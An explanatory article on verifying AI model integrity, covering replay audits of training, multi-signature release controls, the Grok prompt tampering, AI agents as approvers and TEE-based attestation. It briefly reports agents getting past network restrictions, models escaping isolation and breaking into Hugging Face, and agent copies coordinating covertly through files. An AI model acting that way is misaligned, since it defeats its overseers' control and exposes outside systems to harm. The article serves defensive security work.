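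Repeating the whole run wouldn't settle much. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that two honest runs that start from different random weights end in different, equally valid models. Rerunning a short stretch from a saved checkpoint should give nearly the same result each time, but even a tiny difference changes the hash.

The small differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits and has to add 10, 0.4 and 0.4. Starting from the left:

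10 + 0.4 = 10.4, which rounds to 10. Adding 0.4 again gives 10.

Starting from the right:

0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 10 + 0.8 = 10.8, which rounds to 11.

Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel. *DiFR* (2025), which studies the problem when running trained models, reports that the order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the software version and even how busy the machine is. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that each training step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can accumulate into different weights. An honest auditor who repeats the training on a different GPU will probably get a checkpoint with a different hash.

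One solution is to make the arithmetic repeatable. Google DeepMind used "fully deterministic" infrastructure to train Gemini 1, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). An auditor with the same chips and software could then compare hashes, but few outsiders have a lab's hardware. Another approach is to round intermediate results so that small differences disappear before they accumulate, which *Hawkeye* attributes to Srivastava and colleagues (2024). In the toy example, rounding to the nearest 5 turns both 10 and 11 into 10. But two close numbers can still round to different values if a boundary falls between them, as when 12.4 becomes 10 and 12.6 becomes 15.

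The auditor can instead accept any result that is close enough, but a cheat could exploit that tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues cite later work in which attackers produced records that passed Proof-of-Learning's check with less effort than honest training takes. A check on the overall distance between two checkpoints could also miss a change to a few weights, like Mendoza-Smith's edit to 0.016% of a model.

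*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets the tolerance more carefully. It compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for each weight, because later operations can shrink traces of tampering before they reach the weights. It first measures how much gradients differ between honest runs on different GPUs. The auditor then compares the whole spread of differences with this baseline, because the average can be small even when a few differences are large.

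They tested the check against shortcuts, such as skipping data or computing with less precision, and against an attacker who knew the rule and tried to stay just inside the tolerance. None of the attacks succeeded, while each of the three older methods tested, including Proof-of-Learning, failed at least once against the attacker who knew the rule. With fixed training settings, the check wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work. Auditing added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial calibration. On Qwen3, an open language model, keeping evidence only every 2,000 steps cut storage by a factor of 1,996 compared with keeping it at every step.

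These are strong results, but Proof-of-Learning also looked sound until people attacked it. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimiser's state, the running averages that many training programs keep alongside the weights. They also assume that most auditors are honest and that a deposit, which the trainer loses if caught, outweighs the gain from cheating. The deposit might not deter an insider who wants to corrupt a bank's loan decisions, because the company would lose the money.

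Random checks are much better at catching widespread cheating than a single altered stretch. If someone fabricates a share *s* of the segments of a training run and the auditor repeats *k* random ones, Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of catching it at no less than:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If a tenth of the segments are false, 44 checks give:

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ = 0.99, or 99%.

If only one segment in a thousand is false, the same 44 checks give:

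1 − 0.999⁴⁴ = 0.04, or 4%.

The auditor must draw the segments to repeat after the training team has committed to its checkpoints. Otherwise, someone could cheat in the segments they know won't be checked. The auditor should also compare hashes to confirm that each segment starts from the exact weights with which the previous one ended, so that an engineer could only hide an edit inside a segment. But to reliably catch a single false segment, the auditor would have to repeat nearly the whole run.

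Nguyen and colleagues tested their method in 2,700 training runs on models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, which are tiny by current standards. They combined the spot checks with a statistical test of whether the gradients resembled those of honest training. Fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics passed every statistical test the researchers tried, so only the spot checks could expose them. Each set of spot checks took under 1.5 seconds, but the full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, mostly because the verifier also trained a reference model. Nobody could afford that for a leading lab's largest models, so an auditor would have to rely on spot checks and a short calibration run.

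The auditor also needs the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which a developer is unlikely to hand to a bank. Su and colleagues offer no way to keep the data private during a dispute. The developer's own evaluation team could do the replay more easily, as long as the training team can't choose the segments. Even a perfect replay only confirms that the training team followed its stated recipe. If the recipe includes poisoned loan records, the replay will reproduce the poisoned model.

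## How can signatures stop one person from changing a model alone?

A provenance chain records who ran each step in making a model, but the record alone doesn't stop anyone from loading a different file. To prevent that, the serving system (the software that loads a model and answers requests) has to reject any checkpoint that lacks the required signatures, and different people have to hold the signing keys. An insider would then need accomplices or stolen keys to swap the bank's loan model.

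### Turning duties into keys

Three people at the developer sign statements about checkpoint D, whose toy hash is 6:

| Signer | Signed statement |
|---|---|
| Training engineer | Our training run produced the checkpoint with hash 6 |
| Evaluator | The checkpoint with hash 6 scored 91% on the loan test and passed |
| Release officer | I approve the checkpoint with hash 6 for the loan service |

The serving system hashes the files itself and calls the result *h*. It loads them only if there are people *a*, *b* and *r* for whom all of this is true:

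Origin(*a*, *h*) AND Passed(*b*, *h*) AND Approved(*r*, *h*) AND *a* ≠ *b* AND *a* ≠ *r* AND *b* ≠ *r*

Origin(*a*, *h*) means that *a* is on the list of trainers and has validly signed an origin statement for *h*. The other two work the same way for evaluators and release officers.

Suppose the engineer swaps the file after the tests, and the new file has the hash 9. The engineer can sign a new origin statement for 9, but the evaluator's statement still names 6, so Passed(*b*, 9) is false and the system refuses the file. The system also refuses the file if a release officer tries to skip the tests, because there is no evaluator's statement for it. The system must also check the content of each statement, because an honest evaluator will sometimes sign a statement that a checkpoint failed.

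The last three conditions are easy to leave out because software checks keys, not who holds them. If the engineer moves to the evaluation team and keeps the old key, one person can sign as both trainer and evaluator. To prevent this, the system needs a register that links each key to a person. Somebody outside the three teams should maintain the register, since anyone who can edit it can assign a key to a person who doesn't exist.

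Requiring three signatures stops one person from substituting a checkpoint that the others never signed for, but it doesn't ensure that a second person confirms each claim. Only the evaluator vouches for the test score. If the evaluator makes up the 91%, the other two can sign in good faith and the bank gets an untested model. The rule also doesn't stop a behaviour planted before the evaluation. If the test score matters enough, the developer can require two evaluators to run the test separately and both sign.

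### How much a second key helps

If every signature is mandatory, one absent signer can hold up a release. Threshold approval is more flexible, because it requires valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* named people. If an attacker gains control of each key independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least *k* of them is:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed over *i* from *k* to *n*

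C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys out of *n*. Suppose *p* is 2%. If the rule requires both of two keys, the chance is:

0.02² = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

For any two of three keys, there are three possible pairs, plus the case in which all three fall:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012, or 0.12%.

The same formula gives the chance that too few signers are available. The table below assumes that each signer has a 5% chance of being unavailable on a given day. Both inputs are made up for illustration.

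| Rule | Attacker gets enough keys | Too few signers available |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 2% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.04% | 9.8% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.1% |
| Two of ten | 1.6% | Almost 0% |

Requiring signatures from two of three key holders, instead of two of two, triples the attacker's chances but makes a blocked release much rarer. Requiring three of five is better than two of three in both respects. Requiring two of ten is nearly as weak as using a single key, because the attacker has 45 pairs to choose from. "Two-person approval" may therefore provide much less protection than the term suggests if any two engineers from a large team can approve a release.

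These figures all depend on independence. Suppose one administrator controls both keys in the two-of-two rule, perhaps by managing both signers' laptops, and an attacker compromises the administrator with probability 1%. The attacker succeeds by that route or, failing that, by getting the two keys separately:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0004 = 0.0104, or 1.04%.

That is 26 times the original 0.04%. Requiring three of five signatures hardly helps if the same administrator controls all five keys, because the chance is still about 1.01%. The developer would then gain far more by dividing the administrator's powers than by adding signers.

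There are two common ways to enforce a threshold. In the simpler one, each person signs separately and the serving system counts the valid signatures. In the other, the signers share a single key that none of them has in full. The toy private key from before was 7, which the developer can split into 3 and 4. To sign the hash 6, the first holder raises it to the third power and the second raises it to the fourth, each keeping the remainder after division by 33:

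6³ = 216, which leaves 18.

6⁴ = 1,296, which leaves 9.

Multiplying the two gives 162, which leaves a remainder of 30. This is the same signature that the whole key produced. Anyone can check it in the usual way, so a split key works even with a serving system that can only check one signature. But the finished signature doesn't show who took part, which matters in a three-of-five scheme when something goes wrong. Whoever created the key before splitting it might also have kept a copy.

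### Who controls the check?

As with any structural rule, someone who can edit the settings, the list of accepted keys or the checking program can bypass the three-signature rule without stealing a key.

The US research organisation RAND (2024) treats attacks on the access-control system as a separate category in its study of how to stop thieves from copying model weights. It considers breaking the encryption rare and very expensive. Attackers more commonly compromise the authority that issues credentials, which lets them make their own. In the SolarWinds breach, for example, attackers forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud. A developer's register of signers is an authority of this kind.

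The usual safeguard is to require several signatures for changes to the list of keys, the threshold or the checking program as well, preferably from people who don't sign checkpoints. But another program has to check those signatures, and somebody administers that program too. This chain of checks has to end in something that none of the signers can edit.

Hardware can enforce signature checks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI chips handling the most sensitive models should run only signed code. The chip checks its own basic software against keys that the manufacturer built in, and it rejects unsigned versions even if an attacker fully controls the computer around it. The developer still has to decide who may sign the code that runs on top. If the training engineer can sign a new version of the program that checks model signatures, the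 engineer can remove the checks and the chip will still run the program.

Having a different team run the check can also help. OpenAI has done something similar for stopping models. A central system called Control Room can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞. Control Room acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room itself goes down, frontier models used in research stop producing output, much as Kliukovkin's strict mode does not start a model when the signature check can't run.

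If signers keep their keys in hardware devices, malware on a laptop can't copy them, but it might still show the signer one hash and send the device another. A careful signer therefore checks the hash on a second screen that the laptop doesn't control.

If two people each need half an hour to fetch their devices, check the hash and the test report, and sign, 10 releases a month would take 10 hours of work. If the rule also covered 500 experimental checkpoints a day, it would take 500 hours a day, and engineers would soon find a way around it. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar distinction. Inside the isolated areas that hold the most sensitive weights, all code must pass tests and be signed before it runs, and nobody may program interactively. Elsewhere on the secure network, researchers can experiment quickly in confined environments.

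### The Grok prompt change

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone got around xAI's review process for prompt changes and made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt that its chatbot Grok used on X, according to an xAI statement that VentureBeat reproduced. A system prompt is text that the operator puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. The new prompt included an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa.

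xAI admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised further checks so that employees could no longer change the prompt without review. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. In July, a *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published on the website of US senator John Hickenlooper, asked which checks the company had actually put in place.

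The account of an unauthorised change comes from xAI. If this account is right, either nothing enforced the review or somebody with the right access could bypass it. Nobody had to alter the weights, so a signature on them would have stayed valid. A serving system could have stopped the change by requiring a second person's signature on the prompt file, provided the person who made the change couldn't also switch off the check.

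xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change, as Newsday reported. Outsiders can now notice an odd instruction in the published version. But they can't confirm from GitHub that Grok is running that version, and a person who bypasses the review could presumably skip the publication step too.

### Emergencies, shared passwords and careless approvals

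Most organisations have a way to bypass their own rules in an emergency. RAND was particularly worried about "break glass" access, which lets certain people in operations or legal departments reach sensitive material quickly, sometimes including all the relevant encryption keys. These accounts bypass many other defences, and some of their owners know little about security. For its highest security level, RAND therefore recommended having no alternative way to recover the keys that protect the weights.

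That advice suits signing keys better than encryption keys. If a release officer loses a signing key, the developer can register a new one and sign again. But losing the only key to an encrypted checkpoint makes that copy of the model unrecoverable, so the developer would need another copy.

Emergencies often require stopping a model but rarely require loading an unapproved checkpoint. The developer can let any one person on duty stop the model but require the full set of signatures to start a different one. The developer can also have a fallback version signed in advance, so that the host doesn't need an exception when a release breaks at night. If an override is still necessary, it should expire quickly and immediately alert people other than the one who used it.

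Control Room's 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order to stop, so a fast mechanism doesn't shorten the time it takes to decide. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training task got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. Having to find a second approver before giving the order could make stopping a job take even longer.

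If two release officers know each other's passwords, either one can provide both signatures, and the records will still show two names. RAND cites figures that 62% of employees share passwords by text message or email and 57% write them on sticky notes. Personal hardware devices make sharing less convenient, but people can still lend them to colleagues, for example when they go on holiday.

Approvers also sign requests without reading them. Suppose the person who proposes a release is malicious with probability 2%, and the honest second approver signs 90% of requests unread but always catches a bad checkpoint when they look. The chance of a bad release is then about 1.8%, compared with 2% without a second approver. Software can do mechanical checks, such as comparing the checkpoint's hash with the one in the test report, leaving the approver fewer but more meaningful things to check. RAND's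 fourth security level includes occasional tests of employees' integrity. A developer could test diligence similarly by putting a checkpoint with a mismatched hash in the queue and seeing who signs it.

Collusion is harder to deal with. Thiergart and colleagues repeat NIST's advice to rotate the approvers, but neither source spells out the drawback. Rotation requires more key holders, and if any two of them can approve a release, the developer moves closer to the two-of-ten row in the table. It is safer for the system to pick two people at random for each release and accept only their signatures. As long as an attacker can't control the selection, two accomplices would have to wait until the system happened to pick both of them, which with ten signers happens in one release out of 45 on average.

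The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply over how many people should be able to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or not worthwhile. RAND expected more restricted interfaces to ease the conflict, since most people who use a model don't need to read or copy its weights.

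### What standards and labs require

RAND's 2024 recommendations concern theft and explicitly exclude protecting a model from alteration, though many of the same controls help with both. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, describes 38 distinct ways to attack and five security levels for defending against increasingly capable attackers. RAND thought the fifth level, against the top operations of the most capable states, was impossible to reach at the time. The measures that would reduce productivity the most were also the most controversial among RAND's experts.

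The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1 from March 2026, builds on that fifth level and is meant to let AI labs reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its goals include integrity as well as secrecy. It adapts NIST's control on dual authorisation to AI models. Organisations choose which actions need two people, with emphasis on those involving the most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian from the most heavily vetted of five staff groups, whom the organisation rescreens every 13 months. Either a split key or a workflow with several approvers can enforce the rule. The draft also requires two authorised people to be present in the areas where the protected network runs.

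Two people are required partly because a company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether private vetting is good enough for their purpose. They don't require separate signatures for training, evaluation and release, so a lab could follow their dual-authorisation rule with two people from the same team. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but their companies haven't necessarily adopted it, and the contributors may not agree with all of it.

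The labs publish little about who must approve what. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced two-party authorisation for access to model weights, as part of stricter security for its most capable models. The control mainly guards against theft, and customers can't tell from the announcement whether one person could put a different checkpoint into service.

OpenAI has disclosed more about how it makes decisions about its models than about its signing keys. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to the public. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI tightened its requirements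 after an incident in July, when its models escaped their isolated environment during a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

These gates resemble the release officer's duty in the loan example. The account in 日本時事新聞 doesn't mention signatures, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's serving systems would reject a model that had skipped the review. If they wouldn't reject it, someone with enough access could do to a checkpoint what somebody did to Grok's prompt.

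OpenAI wants to add an earlier check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and feedback. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases. If it adopted this check, the training system could require a signature on the documentation before loading the last checkpoint and resuming.

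The evaluator's duty may also be moving partly outside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, introduced assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. An outside assessor with its own signing key would be more independent than an employee, because OpenAI's administrators wouldn't control the key and its managers couldn't order anyone to use it. For now, this is a pilot of assessments, and an assessor who can publish criticism may not be able to block a release.

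### AI agents as approvers

AI agents now write code and operate systems at the labs, so they may request approval for a change or give it. The models that OpenAI's staff use internally can access the company's source code, infrastructure and Slack messages. OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to have an automated reviewer assess risky-looking actions and send them back to the user.

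An agent that works under an engineer's account can sign whatever the engineer can sign. If the same agent also works under the evaluator's account, it can provide both signatures. The register then shows two different people, which satisfies the condition *a* ≠ *b*, but one agent can still approve a change alone. The developer can avoid this by giving each agent its own identity and treating an agent's signature as a signature from whoever controls it. Better still, agents could prepare approvals without having access to the signing keys.

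Suppose the developer goes further and accepts approvals from two AI reviewers, both copies of one model. Let *p* be the chance that a bad checkpoint gets past the first copy, and *c* the chance that it also gets past the second copy once it has fooled the first. Both approve it with probability:

*p* × *c*

If *p* is 2% and the reviewers are independent, *c* is also 2% and the result is 0.04%, as with two independent keys. But copies of one model have the same weights, and so the same blind spots. If a misleading comment in the test report fools one, it will probably fool the other. With *c* at 90%, the result is 1.8%. Randomness in the model's answers may help with careless slips, but not much with an argument that reliably persuades the model.

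The risk is greater if someone has tampered with the reviewing model, because a single altered checkpoint then determines both approvals, just as the administrator controlled both keys. If copies of the current version review its successor, a hidden behaviour in the current version could make them more likely to approve a successor that shares it.

Copies may also coordinate when they aren't supposed to. In the July incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for software packages. Separate accounts and virtual machines wouldn't have made their approvals independent.

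Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices, from different suppliers, on every link between secure sites, because two identical devices would have the same flaws. Two AI reviewers can similarly come from different developers, run under different administrators, and each read the original files instead of the other's summary. Even then, the two models were probably trained on much of the same text, and some of the same tricks may work on both.

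The developer can measure how much they overlap. It could plant 1,000 flaws in test submissions and count what each reviewer misses. If each misses 50 and their mistakes are independent, about 2 or 3 flaws should get past both:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5

If 40 of the 50 planted flaws that the first reviewer missed also get past the second, the second reviewer is catching only 10 of them. The test covers only the kinds of flaws that somebody thought to plant, so a good result doesn't rule out a trick that works on both models. The test also can't detect a model that behaves well because it recognises the test.

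Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised AI models "a distinct form of insider threat", but their first draft contains no measures specific to it. Until such measures exist, two copies of one model should count as a single approver, and at least one signature should come from a person whose key no agent can use. An AI reviewer is still useful as an additional veto. If the rule requires its approval on top of the human signatures, a bad reviewer can delay a release but can't approve one by itself. However, the human signers might start to rely on it and stop checking for themselves. A release officer who reads only an agent's summary of the test report may repeat the agent's mistakes.

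## How can an outsider tell which model is running?

A valid signature on the host's stored copy of the loan model doesn't prove which model is answering the bank. The host might be running last year's version, a smaller model that costs less to serve, or a copy with altered weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models inside TEEs, notes that people often report different test results for what is supposedly the same model at different providers. Those customers usually can't tell whether the provider switched the model or got a setting wrong.

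Remote attestation replaces the host's word with signed evidence from its processor.

### From start-up to signed report

The host runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), now usually a confidential virtual machine. This works like an ordinary rented server, but the processor encrypts its memory so that the host's administrators can't read or alter what is inside. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

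As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory hashes the program that loads the operating system, and that program hashes the operating system's core. The machine combines these hashes into a single value, called a measurement. In a toy version, the measurement starts at 0. For each new hash, the machine adds twice the hash to the old value and keeps the last digit:

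| Loaded at start-up | Hash | Calculation | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 4 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 8 |
| Operating system and serving software | 3 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 4 |
| Start-up settings | 9 | 4 + 18 = 22 | 2 |

The final measurement is 2. If someone modifies the serving software so that its hash becomes 7, the measurement ends at 0 instead.

The bank then sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce together, using a key that belongs to that chip and that the manufacturer has certified. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists what the recipient has to check:

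- The signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate.
- The measurement matches an approved value.
- The nonce is fresh.

Without a fresh nonce, the host could replay a report that it recorded before swapping the software.

In the terms of Birkholz and colleagues, the host's machine is the attester, whoever performs these checks is the verifier, and the bank is the relying party. The chip manufacturer is the endorser because it vouches for the key, and a "reference value provider" supplies the approved measurements. One party can hold several roles, so the bank can be its own verifier. It shouldn't leave that role to the host, which could claim that its own machine had passed even if it hadn't.

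If the serving software is public and anyone can compile an identical copy, the bank can compute the approved measurement on its own. Tinfoil publishes its security-critical code and records the expected measurement of each release in Sigstore's transparency log. Its client software compares the log entry with the machine's report before sending any data.

Intel's Atlas prototype couldn't fully cover GPUs, but NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have a confidential mode, their own keys and their own reports. In Tinfoil's design, the virtual machine checks every GPU's report at start-up and shuts down if any check fails. The checking program is part of the measured software, so a bank that verifies the processor's report indirectly verifies the GPUs too.

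The bank also needs to know that its messages reach the machine that produced the report. Otherwise, the host could pass on a genuine report from an uncompromised machine while a different machine answers. The usual remedy is for the TEE to generate a public key and include it in the report, so that the bank can encrypt its messages to that key. This may not be enough. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine. The problem affected products in use, including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately.

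### How the model's hash gets into the report

The toy measurement covers the firmware, the software and the settings, but not the model. Real systems also omit the model by default, because the processor measures what is present at launch, before the weights load from disk. Such a report proves that the host is running the approved serving software, but not which weights the software has loaded. The host could use the same software to load version 3 of the loan model, or another company's model, and the measurement would still be 2.

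Tinfoil solves this by putting the model's hash into the start-up settings. It divides the disk that holds the model into 4 KB blocks and combines their hashes into one root hash, using a tree like the one in Sigstore's log. The root hash goes into a configuration file, and the hash of that file goes into the settings that the processor measures. A Linux component called dm-verity checks every block as the serving software reads it, and returns an error if the block doesn't match the root hash. The weights may not have loaded yet when the processor signs the report, but the report shows that the machine can't load other weights. In the toy example, a different model changes the hash of the settings, say from 9 to 6, and the measurement from 2 to 6.

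This also protects against changes to the disk after start-up, which Kliukovkin's one-time check misses, because such changes only cause a read error. The hash tree adds about 0.8% to the file size, and loading from a fast disk takes about 80% longer. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity does no further work and the model runs at full speed.

The approved serving software can instead hash the weights itself and add the result to the report. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes this arrangement for a secret model behind an open-source server. The bank trusts the hash because it has inspected the program that calculates it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that hashes the weights once at start-up, then signs a statement for each answer linking that answer to the model's hash, the input and the system prompt. The bank could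 use this statement to show a rejected applicant's lawyer which checkpoint made the decision.

A careless hashing scheme can undermine either method. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that two quite different models could share a hash if the scheme doesn't fix the order of the values. If the software hashes the weights before converting them to another format, the report doesn't cover the converted weights. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design, it heavily emphasised settings that could change the system's behaviour without changing the measurement. A report that covered only the software and the weights would also have missed the change to Grok's system prompt.

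Because the developer keeps the weights secret, the bank can't hash them itself, and Imamura points out that even a complete report then shows only that something with a certain hash is running. The bank has to combine the report with the signed statements from earlier in the model's life. If the report shows that the machine has loaded the checkpoint with hash 6, and the evaluation team has signed a statement that the checkpoint with hash 6 scored 91% on the loan test, the bank knows that the tested model is the one answering. This works only if the two hashes are comparable. Tinfoil's root hash covers a whole disk image and won't equal the hash of the manifest that the release officer signed, so someone at the developer must sign a statement linking the two.

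The bank still has to trust the reported 91% score. Imamura proposes running the test itself inside a TEE, which would sign the score together with the model's hash. This would stop an evaluator from making up a result. The developer could still run many tests and show the bank only the favorable results, so Imamura advises buyers to specify the test they want. The prototype checked a Python script for security flaws, and nobody has yet shown the method working on a large model.

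### Key release

The developer has its own reason to care what the host runs, because an ordinary host can copy the weights. It can send the host an encrypted checkpoint and keep the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and an AI lab, describes how the TEE gets the key:

1. The TEE generates a temporary key pair and obtains a signed report that includes the public key.
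2. It sends the report to a key service.
3. The key service checks the report, including whether the measurement is on the approved list.
4. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the TEE can decrypt it.

This divides control of the model. The developer decides which software may load it but doesn't need to own the machines. The host can start or stop the service but can't read the weights. The bank decides which applications to send, and it can keep them secret from the developer and the host by encrypting them directly to the TEE.

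NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the company's reference architecture for such systems, spells out the division for seven parties:

| Party | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Defining the approved software and protecting the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Data owner (the bank) | Deciding which data may enter and what the logs may keep | Unencrypted weights, model keys or the model's internals |
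| Platform operator (the host) | Keeping the service available and launching it correctly | Unencrypted weights, model keys or the contents of the TEE's memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Correct isolation and measurements, and security updates | Model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Application developer | The application's behaviour, access rules and logging | Model keys or unencrypted weights |
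| Key-release authority | Enforcing the release policy and keeping audit records | Administration of the host's machines, by default |
| End user | Supplying permitted inputs | The model's internals or administrative control |

The second-to-last row is an example of separation of duties. If the key-release authority also administered the host's machines, one person could approve the measurement of a doctored program and then start it.

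NVIDIA says the design doesn't protect against a malicious software image from the model provider, a corrupt administrator at the key service, application software that logs private data, or physical attacks. The malicious image is the most relevant to the bank. If the training engineer also maintains the serving software, they could add a line that approves any application containing a certain phrase. If the developer then puts the new image's measurement on the approved list, the key service releases the key and every check passes. Adding a measurement to the list should therefore require several people's signatures, as releasing a checkpoint does.

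Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to read the source code of the program inside the TEE. Whoever compiles the program could still add something that isn't in the source code, so the two companies also recommend a build process that gives everyone exactly the same result. The bank or the host can then compile the code and compare results.

Where the key service runs also matters. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account can then decrypt the weights after a simple edit to the policy. The provider could also bypass the policy. If the developer runs the key service on its own machine, the provider can no longer do this, but the developer has to build a secure service and verify the attestation reports correctly, which is hard. The key service can also run inside the TEE, so that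 the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this.

Somebody also has to remove outdated entries from the approved list. If the developer retires a version of the serving software because of a security hole but leaves its measurement on the list, an attacker can start the old version, obtain the key and use the hole to access the weights.

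Key release protects the developer more than the bank. A host that wants to serve a cheaper model can run one without the developer's key. The key service would not detect this, so the bank has to verify the machine's report itself.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Each company can currently write its release policy in its own way. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published a proposed common format called the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the hardware evidence that a machine must supply. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign it so that neither can secretly change the terms. A builder can also link the manifest to an OMS signature on the same weights.

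OPAQUE designed it mainly for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own machines. As in the steps above, the key service issues a single-use challenge and encrypts the key for the machine that answers it. The permission also expires, and a machine that doesn't renew it in time must stop serving the model and erase the key, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique. He acknowledges that this needs a suitable clock, and that a change of state in the program doesn't prove that the key has been erased from memory.

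The public demonstration used synthetic evidence. It runs the key service and the model's side in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key and no real weights (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). When Siddique ran it with an approved measurement, the program released the key, and when he changed the measurement, it refused. The format's 91 test cases also passed, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. These results show that the program's logic works, but they don't show whether a real machine keeps the weights secret. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The specification is still a developer preview, so the bank can't yet expect suppliers to support it.

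### The effect on speed

Three studies timed models on recent NVIDIA GPUs with and without confidential mode: *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026).

| Study | GPUs | Task | Throughput lost |
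|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | Answering requests, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Answering requests, poorly suited software or workload | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 | Answering requests | 13–27% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Answering requests | 15–17% |

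For the smaller model that Wang and colleagues at Mozilla's Anonym tested, throughput fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens (pieces of text) per second, a loss of 15%. They report larger gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower figure. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token.

The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took about 12 millionths of a second longer. In a simulated step of text generation with 181 commands, the time rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled the commands into one, it rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. This explains why the same hardware can lose 1% or 40% of its speed.

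Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from reports of small slowdowns. NVIDIA, which has a similar interest, advertises up to 98% of normal speed. A host that hasn't tuned its software should probably expect a slowdown closer to those in the other two studies. If it lost 20% of its speed, it would need 125 GPUs to do the work of 100. Asad and Grunseid also didn't measure how long confidential machines take to start, which matters to a host that often adds and removes machines.

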